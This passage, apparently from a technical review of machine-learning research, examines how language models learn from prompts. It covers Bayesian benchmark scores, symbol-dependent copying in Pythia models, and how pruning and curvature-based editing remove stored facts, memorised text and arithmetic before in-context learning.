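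Larger models gave more correct answers, but their scores were not detectably better. Among 32 models with 0.8 to 675 billion weights, size had a rank correlation of 0.39 with accuracy and 0.10 with the score. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with the score is −0.26 to 0.43, so a moderate benefit from size remains possible. Instruction tuning lowered the score in both families that allowed a comparison, from 0.47 to 0.39 in Ministral 3 and from 0.45 to 0.31 in Qwen3.

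These scores describe the newest models with little or no reasoning before the answer, because their providers expose probabilities only in that mode. Claude Fable 5, which used limited reasoning, answered 99% of the final queries that its safety filter let through, but Anthropic doesn't expose its probabilities. A low score in one mode is therefore weak evidence of what the same model can work out when it has time to reason.

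Wrong answers are informative even without an exact Bayesian answer for comparison. Among the complete configurations run through providers' interfaces, 46% of wrong answers had the wrong length, and 41% repeated an output from the demonstrations word for word. After eight demonstrations, 70% of errors were copies. An induction head or a similar mechanism would produce such copying errors.

Models also switched from right answers to wrong ones as they saw more demonstrations. Over 98 configurations, a new demonstration turned a wrong answer into a right one 13,702 times and a right answer into a wrong one 6,545 times. In 24% of the cases where a model had solved a task at some point, its final answer was wrong. On a larger set of 480 tasks, the Bayesian reference switched from wrong to right 406 times and from right to wrong 46 times. All 46 of those errors came at the first or second demonstration,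 and the reference later returned to the right answer every time.

The four-program example shows that losing a right answer can be rational. It would be irrational if the demonstrations had already ruled out every other answer, but which answers they rule out depends on the programs considered. Some of the reversals may also be noise. When Ozelim and Zenil sent Claude Fable 5 identical prompts a second time, 14% of its answers changed.

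### The prior that nobody mentioned

The induction prompt states only that a fixed hidden program produced the outputs. It doesn't describe the preference for short programs, the limit on length or F. A model's prior might reasonably favor programs that a person would write in Python, which would make it very different from the reference prior. The model's distance from the reference therefore depends on both its prior and how well it updated on the evidence.

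Other experiments suggest that both the model's prior and how it updates that prior matter. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their errors came from poor priors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) supplied the prior. One of its tasks, which uses invented names and randomly chosen probabilities, asks the model to classify imaginary proteins from experimental results. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. When allowed to reason, recent models calculated the simpler posteriors exactly, and with code they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

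A model that could reason and run code might therefore do much better on F-ICL if the prompt described the machine and the prior. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that they haven't tested this. They propose comparing the current prompt with one that gives a full description, and with another that also explains how they selected the tasks.

How the outputs were chosen also distorts the scores. Most outputs are short and simple under the prior, so Ozelim and Zenil set quotas for longer and more complex ones. Every continuation output has at least three bits, yet the reference gives an average probability of 37% that the output ends after one bit and 82% that it ends after two. A model that correctly expects more bits loses points. On the outputs the models saw, the reference lost 2.65 bits per symbol, while random guessing lost only 1.59. Of 80 configurations, 39 predicted these outputs better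 than the reference did. A score below 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model predicted worse than guessing.

Predictions of when an output ends account for 89% of the divergence in the continuation task. The models also predicted endings poorly. Before the first bit, when the reference probability of an ending is zero, the median model assigned it 44%. Ozelim and Zenil suspect that habits from chat training play a part, but they didn't test this. The prompt marked the end with a full stop, and replacing it with an x changed the divergence by up to 0.24 bits in four of the five models they tried. The largest change is greater than the average distance between random keystrokes and the reference.

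When Ozelim and Zenil ignored endings and compared only the probabilities of 0 and 1, 69 of 80 configurations were still farther from the reference than random keystrokes. But the gap was much smaller, and the ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the original one (a rank correlation of 0.18). The main result therefore holds in a weaker form, but the findings about size and instruction tuning may mostly reflect how models predict endings.

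More evidence also helped on the induction task. When Ozelim and Zenil counted only prompts with at least seven demonstrations, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.49, and 25 of 81 configurations exceeded 0.5. With that many demonstrations, the reference allows only one possible answer for most queries, so these figures are based on few cases.

### Limits that hold for other priors

A different machine would give programs different lengths and therefore a different prior. In theory, the lengths on two general-purpose machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number could easily be as large as the lengths of the programs here, which are at most 37 bits. Ozelim and Zenil reply with limits that apply to any Bayesian predictor that doesn't rule out the truth in advance.

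Suppose that such a predictor gives the true program a prior weight of w. The true program predicts every symbol of its output with certainty, so the predictor must give the whole output a probability of at least w. If Q is the probability that it gives to each symbol as that symbol appears, then

Σ −log₂ Q(symbol) ≤ −log₂ w

For example, with a prior weight of 1/1,024, the predictor's total loss is at most 10 bits, however long the output is. It loses at least one bit each time its most probable symbol is wrong, so it can make at most ten such mistakes. If its prior includes the reference, a similar limit applies to how much more it can lose than the reference.

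The models lost more than 10 bits on 86.7% of the continuation outputs and more than 20 bits on 39.3%. These losses are weaker evidence against Bayesian prediction than they appear. A loss of more than 10 bits rules out only priors that give the true program a weight above 1/1,024, and F gives a five-instruction program a weight of 1/65,536. The reference, which is Bayesian by construction, lost an average of about 17 bits per output on the same tasks (2.65 bits on each of about 6.5 symbols, including the end symbol).

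The limit also implies that the loss per symbol must eventually approach zero, since a constant loss would eventually exceed any fixed total. From the fifth symbol to the eighth, the models were still losing 2.3 bits per symbol, but 1.7 of those came from predicting endings. The loss from predicting the output's binary digits was 0.6 bits per symbol and was falling as a Bayesian predictor's would. Ozelim and Zenil accept that outputs this short can't exclude a prior that gives the truth a very small weight. The argument also doesn't cover induction, because the prompt never reveals the answer to the repeated query.

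Another test needs no reference. A Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible next observation, weighted by how likely it considers each observation. This condition is called the martingale property. In the four-program example, the output for 0 has a 76% chance of being 00, which would make 10 certain, and a 24% chance of being 0, which would reduce the probability of 10 to 10%. The weighted average is 79%, which matches the probability of 10 before the observation. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which language models violated this property on several synthetic tasks. A violation is evidence that a model is not doing Bayesian updating from any prior, while a low anchored score is evidence against only one prior.

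Researchers can also avoid the problem of the unstated prior by training a model on tasks drawn from that prior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes such tests on small transformers. Each training example uses a new random mapping or process, and the tests compare the model's uncertainty at each position with that of the exact posterior. A network trained this way on F's programs would also fill a gap in F-ICL, where none of the simple predictors that Ozelim and Zenil tried scored above 0.5 unless they had built it from the reference.

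### Rules that depend on the symbols

F-ICL's twin tasks provide evidence that depends less on the prior. Swapping every 0 and 1 in a task gives a twin with the same structure, so a model that had found the rule should solve both and swap its answer. The median model gave the swapped answer only 52% of the time. A prior that treats 0 and 1 differently, as the uncorrected version of F does, could explain some of the failures, but that explanation is weaker when the demonstrations leave only one possible answer.

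Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, looked for the same dependence on particular symbols in ordinary vocabulary. They wanted to know whether in-context learning is memorisation or a symbolic algorithm, meaning a procedure that works in the same way whatever symbols it receives. They gave pretrained models six tasks, with 1,000 examples of each. Four used randomly chosen tokens, which makes it practically impossible for the prompts to have appeared in training:

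- copying the token that followed an earlier sequence
- doing the same when different random tokens interrupt the two occurrences
- copying the token at a given position in a list
- giving the label that goes with a token somewhere in a list, which is close to item detection

The other two tasks needed stored knowledge as well. In one, the model translated common words after seeing examples. In the other, it had to answer as though two countries had swapped capitals.

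Niu and colleagues used the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights and come with saved copies from throughout training. They checked the results on LLaMA models. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights copied sequences with at least 93% accuracy, and memorised text can't explain this because the sequences were random.

Small changes to the tasks caused much larger errors. The accuracy of the largest Pythia model fell from 99.9% to 70.7% when ten random tokens interrupted each ten-token pattern. In lists of four tokens, it copied the first correctly 78% of the time and the last 90%, but the second only 22% and the third 30%. Picking one of the four at random would be correct 25% of the time, so for the middle positions the model had apparently learned to copy a token from the list but not which one. Its accuracy in the labelling task with two labels fell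 from 99% to 67% when ten distracting tokens were added.

Niu and colleagues found that even plain copying was less accurate for rarer tokens, with a correlation of −0.76 in the largest model. Counting each token's frequency in the training data was impractical, so they estimated it from the order in which the tokenizer had created its tokens, since it creates common ones first. Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads as copying tokens regardless of what they are. If the copying were strictly symbolic, accuracy would be the same for all tokens.

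The copying rule itself may change with the token, but a general rule could also produce this result. Rare tokens appear in few training examples, so their vectors may be poorly developed, and a general rule could fail to match or reproduce them reliably. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which is one reason to look for rules inside the network. The frequency estimate is also rough, because developers often train the tokenizer on different text from the model.

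The checkpoints show that copying appeared suddenly, between steps 512 and 1,000 of 143,000, and worked on common tokens first. The gap between common and rare tokens then narrowed until about step 20,000 and stayed roughly constant after that. It was similar in models of different sizes. Niu and colleagues conclude that neither more training nor more weights would remove the gap. Their data support this for the Pythia models, but the largest has 12 billion weights, far fewer than many of the models in F-ICL.

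Translation, by contrast, improved gradually throughout training and with model size, while accuracy on the swapped capitals fluctuated. Niu and colleagues also measured how many separate directions in the final running vector strongly favoured the correct token. In all six tasks this number peaked at around step 20,000 and then declined, even though accuracy developed differently across the tasks. They suggest that this reflects how the model learns to generalise, but the evidence is a similarity in timing, and they did not intervene on these directions to test whether accuracy depended on them.

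## Pruning OPT and LLaMA: facts go before in-context learning

A high score on a task doesn't show how much of the network a model needs for it. Jin and colleagues studied this by removing weights from language models and recording which abilities failed first. Their main experiments used two pretrained OPT models, with 13 and 30 billion weights, and two pretrained LLaMA models, with 13 and 33 billion. The tasks appeared only in the prompt.

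### Removing weights in one pass

Traditional pruning often alternates between removing weights and retraining the network to repair the damage. Jin and colleagues estimated that retraining models of this size at every level of sparsity would cost at least millions of dollars. SparseGPT and Wanda avoid this cost by pruning a model only once. Both run a small sample of text through the model and use the inputs that reach each layer to choose which weights to remove.

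SparseGPT tries to keep each layer's output the same. Let W be a weight matrix and X the inputs that the sample text sends to it. The method looks for a mask M of zeros and ones, and adjusted weights Ŵ, that make this quantity small:

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so a zero in the mask removes a weight. SparseGPT treats each row of W separately. If it removes the weight w_m and adjusts the rest of the row as well as possible, the remaining error is

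ε_m = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm, where H = XXᵀ

The error is small if the weight is small, if its input is usually close to zero, or if other inputs carry almost the same information. For example, if two inputs are always equal and have weights of 3 and 1, SparseGPT can remove the 1 and raise the 3 to 4 without changing the output. In practice it adjusts only some of the remaining weights, because adjusting all of them would take too much computation.

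Wanda gives each weight a score, which is its size multiplied by the overall size of its input in the sample:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

A weight of 2 on an input of size 0.1 scores 0.2, so Wanda removes it before a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1, which scores 0.5. It removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row and leaves the others unchanged. In the example with two equal inputs, it would remove the weight of 1 and keep the weight of 3, and the output would shrink by a quarter.

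Jin and colleagues pruned the attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold more than 97.5% of each model's weights. Moderate pruning with SparseGPT did little harm to the prediction of ordinary text, as measured by perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between). At 60% sparsity, perplexity rose from 10.9 to 12.2 in OPT-30B and from 5.9 to 8.5 in LLaMA-33B. At 80% sparsity, it was about 35 in both.

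### From stored answers to new rules

The tasks range from questions that a model can answer only from its weights to rules that it can learn only from the prompt. The first kind are closed-book questions, which come with only one solved example to show the format. Jin and colleagues took 7,993 of these from the trivia collection TriviaQA and 2,032 from WebQuestions.

Open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. Jin and colleagues used 881 TriviaQA questions whose passages were short enough for the models, and 7,700 questions from NaturalQuestions, which is based on Google searches. A model can also answer these from memory, so the next task uses passages from DisentQA that contradict the stored fact with a made-up answer. Only the made-up answer counts as correct.

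In all of these tasks, a model that reads the prompt can copy its answer from the passage. Jin and colleagues also wanted tasks in which it had to work out a rule and apply it to a new input. They rejected the usual example, translation, because it depends on knowledge of both languages. Their program instead drew a new random classifier for each prompt. As in the sorting task, it used lists of four integers from −10 to 10, 32 balanced demonstrations and 2,048 prompts per task. There were three kinds of classifier:

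- A linear classifier divides the space of possible lists in two with a flat boundary. In effect, it multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold.
- A two-layer network multiplies the list by a random matrix, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by a second random matrix to choose between two labels.
- A decision tree asks whether one of the numbers is negative, then asks the same about another position that depends on the first answer. The two answers together select one of four labels.

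### How much pruning each task tolerates

For each task, Jin and colleagues reported the highest sparsity at which the average accuracy of the four models stayed within 5% of its unpruned value. The 5% is relative, so an accuracy of 40% could fall to 38%. They also applied the measure to the sorted-list and even-number tasks.

| Task | Sparsity tolerated with SparseGPT |
|---|---|
| Closed-book, TriviaQA | 30% |
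| Closed-book, WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book, TriviaQA | 50% |
| Open-book, NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Passage contradicts the stored fact | 70% |
| Linear classifier | 60% |
| Two-layer network | 60% |
| Decision tree | 70% |
| Is the list sorted? | 60% |
| Does the list contain an even number? | 70% |

The models therefore began losing facts at about half the sparsity at which they began losing the ability to use the prompt. To check whether this was specific to SparseGPT or to these models, Jin and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with two versions of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model and with two other pruning methods, Wanda and LLM-Pruner. LLM-Pruner removes whole groups of connected weights instead of scattered ones.

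| Method and models | Closed-book TriviaQA | Open-book TriviaQA | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, OPT and LLaMA | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Wanda, OPT and LLaMA | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| SparseGPT, Pythia | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| LLM-Pruner, LLaMA (7 and 13 billion weights) | 0% | 5% | 20% |

The order is the same in every row, but the amounts differ greatly, so a statement such as "in-context learning survives 60% sparsity" is true only of a particular method and set of models. Strict marking doesn't seem to explain the order. When Jin and colleagues let the LLaMA models write 32 tokens and accepted the right answer anywhere among them, the tolerated sparsity stayed at 30% for closed-book questions and rose from 40% to 50% for open-book ones.

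Pruning might also favour some abilities because of the sample text it uses. A few passages require general skills such as copying a name, but very few of the facts a model knows, so a method that preserves outputs on those passages could preserve the skills better. Jin and colleagues' experiment with unpruned OPT models avoids this problem by comparing models of different sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 to 13 billion weights lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%. On the open-book and contradicting passages, a model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5% of the largest. On the three classifiers, a model with 1.3 billion weights came within 1.8, 1.4 and 0.1 percentage points of the largest.

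Jin and colleagues summarise both experiments by saying that shrinking a model by more than 30% harms fact recall. The pruning results support that figure, but the comparison of unpruned models can't support it because the next model down from 30 billion weights is already 57% smaller.

### What a 5% drop removes

A 5% relative drop in accuracy means a larger loss of ability on tasks where guesses are often right. On closed-book questions, a model that knows nothing scores close to zero, so a pruned model that loses 5% of its accuracy has lost about 5% of what it could do. But suppose an unpruned model scores 65% on a task with two equally common labels, 15 points above chance. A 5% relative drop takes it to 61.75%, so it loses 3.25 of those 15 points, or 22% of its margin over chance, and still counts as unharmed.

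This hypothetical score is realistic. In one of Jin and colleagues' plots, LLaMA-13B's accuracy on linear classifiers falls from about 70% to below 60% as pruning increases. The distortion is smaller for the decision tree, which has four labels and a chance accuracy of 25%. At an accuracy of 40%, a 5% relative drop would remove 13% of the margin above chance.

The problem gets worse as the unpruned score approaches chance. If a model scores 52.5% on a two-way task, pruning could destroy its ability, leaving it at 50%, with a relative drop of less than 5%. A fairer test would allow the model to lose 5% of its margin above chance on each task. For the model that scores 65%, that would be 0.75 points, which is less than the standard error of its score over 2,048 prompts (about 1 point). Applying this test reliably would require more prompts.

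Jin and colleagues tested whether the classifiers were so easy that even a badly damaged model could learn them. They lengthened the lists for the linear classifier from four numbers to eight and then sixteen. With eight numbers, the models tolerated 80% sparsity, compared with 60% for four. With sixteen, even the unpruned models scored close to chance, and Jin and colleagues drew no conclusion.

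A harder version of the same task is unlikely to need fewer weights, especially since SparseGPT had raised perplexity severalfold by 80% sparsity. A lower starting score would explain the result better. If the unpruned models averaged 57% with eight numbers, a 5% relative drop would remove 41% of their margin over 50% chance. The check therefore gives little reason to think that in-context learning of hard rules survives heavy pruning.

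Chance accuracy can't explain why the models tolerated 50–60% sparsity on open-book questions but only 30–40% on closed-book ones, because a guesser scores near zero on both. This is strong evidence that the ability to read an answer from the prompt outlasts the ability to recall it. The evidence that learning a new rule also outlasts recall comes mostly from comparing unpruned models of different sizes. If the largest OPT model scored 65% on linear classifiers, the smallest model's 1.8-point deficit would be only 12% of the largest model's 15-point margin over chance, even though the smallest has less than a twentieth of the weights.

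The 70% figure for contradicting passages may overstate how well models keep the ability to answer from a passage after pruning. In that task the stored fact competes with the passage, so some of the apparent robustness could come from losing the fact. Pruning raised OPT-30B's accuracy on the task by 9.7%.

### Later studies of knowledge and memorisation

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, seem to confirm the pattern on a larger scale. They pruned ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion weights and fitted the results with a formula:

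L = L₀ · P₀ · (1 − r)^α

L₀ is the unpruned score, L is the pruned score, r is the fraction of the model removed, and P₀ is a correction for the starting level. A larger α means the score falls faster as r increases. They found an α of 0.22 for reasoning tasks and 2.42 for question answering. With their values of P₀, a model that loses half its weights keeps 82% of its reasoning score but only 27% of its question-answering score.

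The comparison is weaker evidence about facts than it appears. The only question-answering task in the main study was CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage supplied in the prompt. By Jin and colleagues' classification it is an open-book task, which should hold up well under pruning. The reasoning tasks are multiple-choice, and random guessing would average about 35% on them. OPT-13B scored 58% before pruning, so it would keep 60% of its score even if it only guessed. At 90% sparsity the formula predicts that models keep 57% of their score. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't describe a score that levels off at chance, and much of the apparent resilience of reasoning may come from this leveling off.

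Another experiment by Sengupta and colleagues fits this explanation. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, α was 3.53 for CoQA but 0.52 for CommonsenseQA, which also tests question answering but is multiple-choice. They also combined SparseGPT with methods that remove whole layers or narrow every layer, and these may damage reading more than removing scattered weights does.

Accuracy on factual questions does collapse under rougher pruning in a newer family of models, Qwen3. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, removed the smallest two of every four neighbouring weights, or the smallest four of every eight. With about 42% of all weights removed, the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on factual questions from FreebaseQA fell from 50.56% to 0.22% under two-of-four pruning and to 1.33% under four-of-eight.

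However, these methods damaged almost everything. Perplexity rose from 9.7 to 103 with one method and 61 with the other. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, fell from 77% to 31% and 36%, where guessing would score 25%. By contrast, 40% sparsity raised OPT-13B's perplexity only from 11.5 to 11.9 in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The collapse in Qwen3 therefore wasn't a loss of facts alone.

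In Kodathala and Vunnam's own, more careful method, a Gemini model chose which layers to prune further in each round, and the program undid any round that raised perplexity by more than 15%. At 43% sparsity, the 8-billion-weight model's FreebaseQA accuracy fell to 25.16%, half the original, while the 4-billion-weight version's fell from 32.43% to 2.08%. The smaller model kept 42% of its MMLU margin above the 25% expected from guessing, but only 6% of its FreebaseQA accuracy. Pruning thus seems to harm a model's ability to produce a fact more than its ability to pick the right answer from a list. But MMLU also tests knowledge, and Kodathala and Vunnam included no task that required a model to learn a rule from the prompt.

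Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, studied memorised text instead of facts. They pruned whole attention heads from GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They attached an on–off switch to every head and trained only the switches, with a penalty for each head left on and another for predicting Wikipedia text worse than the full model did. This turned off 729 of the 1,200 heads. They then gave the model the first 32 tokens of passages it had memorised and counted how often it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The count fell by 91.5%, from 5,540 to 473. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

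Turning off 729 randomly chosen heads cut the count even further, to 330, but raised perplexity to 147, so a low count alone could just mean that the model is broken. The improvement in perplexity is also less reassuring than it looks, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro had trained the switches on text from the same collection as the test passages, though not on the passages themselves.

Exact reproduction is also easy to break, because one wrong token spoils the whole passage. If a pruned model got each token right 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only about 10% of the 32-token passages. So a 90% loss of exact copies could come from a fairly small loss of stored information. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report that the gap between the model's first- and second-choice tokens shrank by half on memorised passages and much less on others, so the effect was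 at least partly specific to memorised text. They didn't test in-context learning.

Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, also reduces memorisation. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) applied it to Pythia models and tested them on 5,000 training passages. In the largest model, the share of passages reproduced fell from 2.2% to 1.4% when they pruned attention and feed-forward parts together, and to 0.8% when they pruned attention alone. Pruning attention alone also harmed ordinary prediction the most, raising perplexity from 7.4 to 10.8. The numbers are small and somewhat noisy. For one of the smaller models, the share reproduced before pruning was about three times as high in one set of comparisons as in the other, a difference that pruning can't explain.

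### When pruning improves the answers

Pruning sometimes made models better at using the prompt. On the sorted-list and even-number tasks, the LLaMA models became noticeably more accurate at some levels of sparsity. Jin and colleagues compared each pruned model's answers with the correct answers and with its default answers, the ones it gave without demonstrations. As accuracy rose, the answers usually moved away from the defaults. For LLaMA-33B at 60% sparsity, for example, the demonstrations changed more answers than in the unpruned model. Jin and colleagues suggest that pruning may strengthen the prompt's influence, but they didn't test this.

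Part of the pattern follows from the design of the task. Suppose a model gives every list the same label without demonstrations. If it keeps giving that label when demonstrations are added, it scores 50% on balanced queries. To reach 70%, it has to give a different label on at least 20% of them. Any large improvement from near chance therefore requires the model to give its default answer less often, whatever caused the improvement. But random changes of label would have left accuracy at 50%, so the pruned models must have been using some information about the lists.

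That information may not have been the intended rule. On the sorting task, a model could improve well beyond chance by relying more often on the shortcut of comparing only the first and last numbers.

A more targeted experiment supports the idea that removing weights can stop a competing behavior from interfering with a model's answers. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) studied wrong answers that repeat a label from the demonstrations. Such errors made up 70% of mistakes on F-ICL after eight demonstrations. They used a vowel-counting task to look for "copying neurons". A neuron is one of the intermediate values that a layer computes, and removing it means setting the weights that produce it to zero. In one example, the prompt gives 2 for "Dolphin" and 5 for "Beautiful", then asks about "Octopus". The right answer is 3, and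 answering 2 or 5 would be a copying error.

To find the neurons responsible, Ali and colleagues scaled each neuron's weights from zero to their full value in 20 steps and measured how much this moved probability from the right answer to the copied ones. They used 300 prompts for these measurements and another 100 to choose which layer to prune and how many neurons to remove. Pruning between 3% and 8% of the neurons in a single layer worked best, depending on the model.

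Removing these neurons improved accuracy on most of the other tasks, with no further adjustment. GPT-2 Small went from 17% to 55% at continuing the alphabet after two examples, and from 52% to 57% at picking the largest number in a list after four. Accuracy fell on some tasks. For example, OPT-350M went from 36% to 34% at naming the last item in a list after two examples. Removing the same number of random neurons usually changed little. A Llama model could still find information in a long prompt without the targeted neurons, and its average accuracy on a set of retrieval tests went from 98.4% to 98.2%. The neurons therefore seem to encourage copying in the wrong place without being needed for copying in general.

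Ali and colleagues chose the neurons with prompts in which the right answer never appeared among the demonstrations. A model can do better on such prompts by avoiding labels it has already seen, which would also help on many of their test tasks. Sentiment classification is a useful control because balanced demonstrations always include the correct label. Accuracy on it still rose, but only from 88.1% to 89.8% with two demonstrations and by 0.2 points with four or six. Some of the larger gains on other tasks may therefore come from avoiding repetition rather than recognising the rule better.

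Their method can't determine what happened in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments use two labels, and both appear in every prompt, so any wrong answer is also a label from the demonstrations. A copying error therefore looks the same as a preference for one label.

### Surviving pruning does not mean using few weights

Jin and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that a remarkably small set of weights is responsible for in-context learning. A 13-billion-weight model at 60% sparsity still has more than 5 billion weights, and the experiment doesn't measure how many of those the task uses.

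The ability could also be duplicated many times across the whole network. If many heads can each do the same job, removing most of them still leaves enough to do it, just as a backup head can hide the effect of an ablation. In-context learning would then survive pruning because it uses many weights. SparseGPT makes the results harder to interpret because it also adjusts the remaining weights, so the pruned model may perform the task partly with weights that did something else before. Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and the models tolerated less pruning with it.

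To show that a task depends on few weights, an experimenter would have to choose which weights to keep for that task, then check that they are both sufficient and necessary for it. SparseGPT and Wanda instead choose weights by their effect on general text. Pruning can also target a single task, and researchers have used it this way to isolate small circuits in models built to have few connections.

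As a step towards locating the two abilities, Jin and colleagues pruned LLaMA-13B's attention and feed-forward weights separately. Removing the same proportion of either did similar harm to linear classification. On closed-book questions, removing 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. This agrees with the view that feed-forward layers hold many of the stored facts. But this model has about twice as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so pruning the same proportion removes more of them. If the harm to classification was equal, each attention weight mattered about twice as much to classification, on average, as each feed-forward weight.

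The unpruned OPT models give better evidence about how many weights in-context learning needs. A network with 1.3 billion weights did nearly as well on the classifiers as one with 30 billion, so 1.3 billion weights are enough for this level of performance. The larger model may still use more than that for the task, since training may have spread the same procedure across more of its weights.

Jin and colleagues suggest that facts go first because each independent fact needs its own storage, so the number of weights has to grow with the number of facts. A single general procedure could learn many different rules from a prompt, perhaps by doing something like gradient descent (the method that adjusts weights in training) inside the network's computations. They did not test this conjecture. It also wouldn't apply to every procedure, since arithmetic fails along with the facts under a different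 kind of weight removal.

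## Removing low-curvature weights: arithmetic fails with the facts

When Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a pretrained model that seemed to support memorised text, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, arithmetic suffered at least as much as factual recall. Yet adding two numbers looks like a clear case of a procedure, because one method works for all sums. A short program can also generate the sums and mark the answers.

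Merullo and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. Their main model was the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and they gave it the tasks only in the prompt. Their method removes patterns that span a whole weight matrix, whereas SparseGPT and Wanda remove individual weights.

### Sharp alone, flat on average

Suppose an experimenter changes a model's weights slightly in some direction, raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions. The model's loss on a text is sharply curved in that direction if the model then predicts the text much worse, and flat if the loss hardly changes.

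Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to particular weights breaks exact recall. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many examples, which makes directions in weight space that are used only for recall look flat. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 passages and one direction matters only for reciting one of them. Its curvature is 100 for that passage and 0 for the others, so its average is 0.1. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is 1. The recitation direction is therefore ten times flatter on average, even though it is 100 times sharper on its own passage.

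A low average therefore means that a direction matters for few of the sampled texts, or matters only slightly. Stored passages fit this description, but so does a general procedure that few texts require.

### Ranking the components

An exact table of curvature has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for this model. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which describes each weight matrix W with two much smaller matrices:

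A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

Here a is the vector that enters W, and g is the gradient at W's output, which measures how fast the loss changes as each output value changes. Both come from about 20 million tokens of text. Apart from scaling, A is the same kind of matrix as SparseGPT's H, so the gradients are the main addition.

The eigenvectors of A are separate directions in the input, and each one's eigenvalue, μ, is the average squared size of the inputs along it. The eigenvectors of G and their eigenvalues, λ, describe the gradients in the same way. Pairing an output direction uᵢ with an input direction vⱼ gives one component of W. Its size in W and its estimated curvature are

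Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Πᵢⱼ = λᵢμⱼ

The curvature is high only if inputs are often large along vⱼ and the loss is sensitive to changes along uᵢ. The method ranks the components by curvature, keeps just enough of the top ones to make up a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the values of λ are 3 and 1 and those of μ are 4 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total, so a 60% threshold removes the other three.

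Merullo and colleagues applied this threshold to the two feed-forward matrices that read the running vector in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They chose the layers and the threshold by testing many combinations on memorised passages.

### Verbatim recitation

Before the model was edited, memorised and ordinary text activated its directions to different degrees. At the input to layer 22's feed-forward part, memorised text produced 23.1% more activation than ordinary text along the half of the directions with the lowest curvature, while ordinary text produced 26% more along the 10% with the highest.

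They then gave the model 64 tokens from passages it had memorised and counted how often it reproduced the next 48 exactly. In a second test, the model had to produce the last eight tokens of historical quotations. For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, a method that takes a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. The list didn't include the quotations.

The curvature edit reduced exact recitation of the passages from 99.9% to 3.4%, and BalancedSubnet reduced it to 6.0%. On the quotations, which neither method had targeted, recitation was 16.1% after the curvature edit and 60.0% after BalancedSubnet. Both methods did similar damage to ordinary prediction, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8 with the curvature edit and to 23.6 with BalancedSubnet.

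Exact matching exaggerates small losses, but the edited model's continuations were usually far from the memorised text. On average, the edit distance between them was about 70% of the memorised text's length.

Curvature may not be the best guide to memorised text. Merullo and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components by size and needs no data. Removing the smallest components reduced recitation to 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. Curvature had a clearer advantage on the quotations in a 1-billion-weight model, where it reduced recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for singular value decomposition.

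An image classifier provided a cleaner test, because Merullo and colleagues had given 10% of its training images random labels that it could only memorise. Before the curvature edit, the classifier gave the random label for 81.6% of the mislabelled images. After the edit, it did so for 3.5% and gave the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### Facts, sums and logic

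The table gives the language model's scores in per cent. The last five tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA, closed-book | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| OpenBookQA, with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
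| GSM8K, school word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Web of Lies (who is telling the truth?) | 82.4 | 82.8 | 82.0 |

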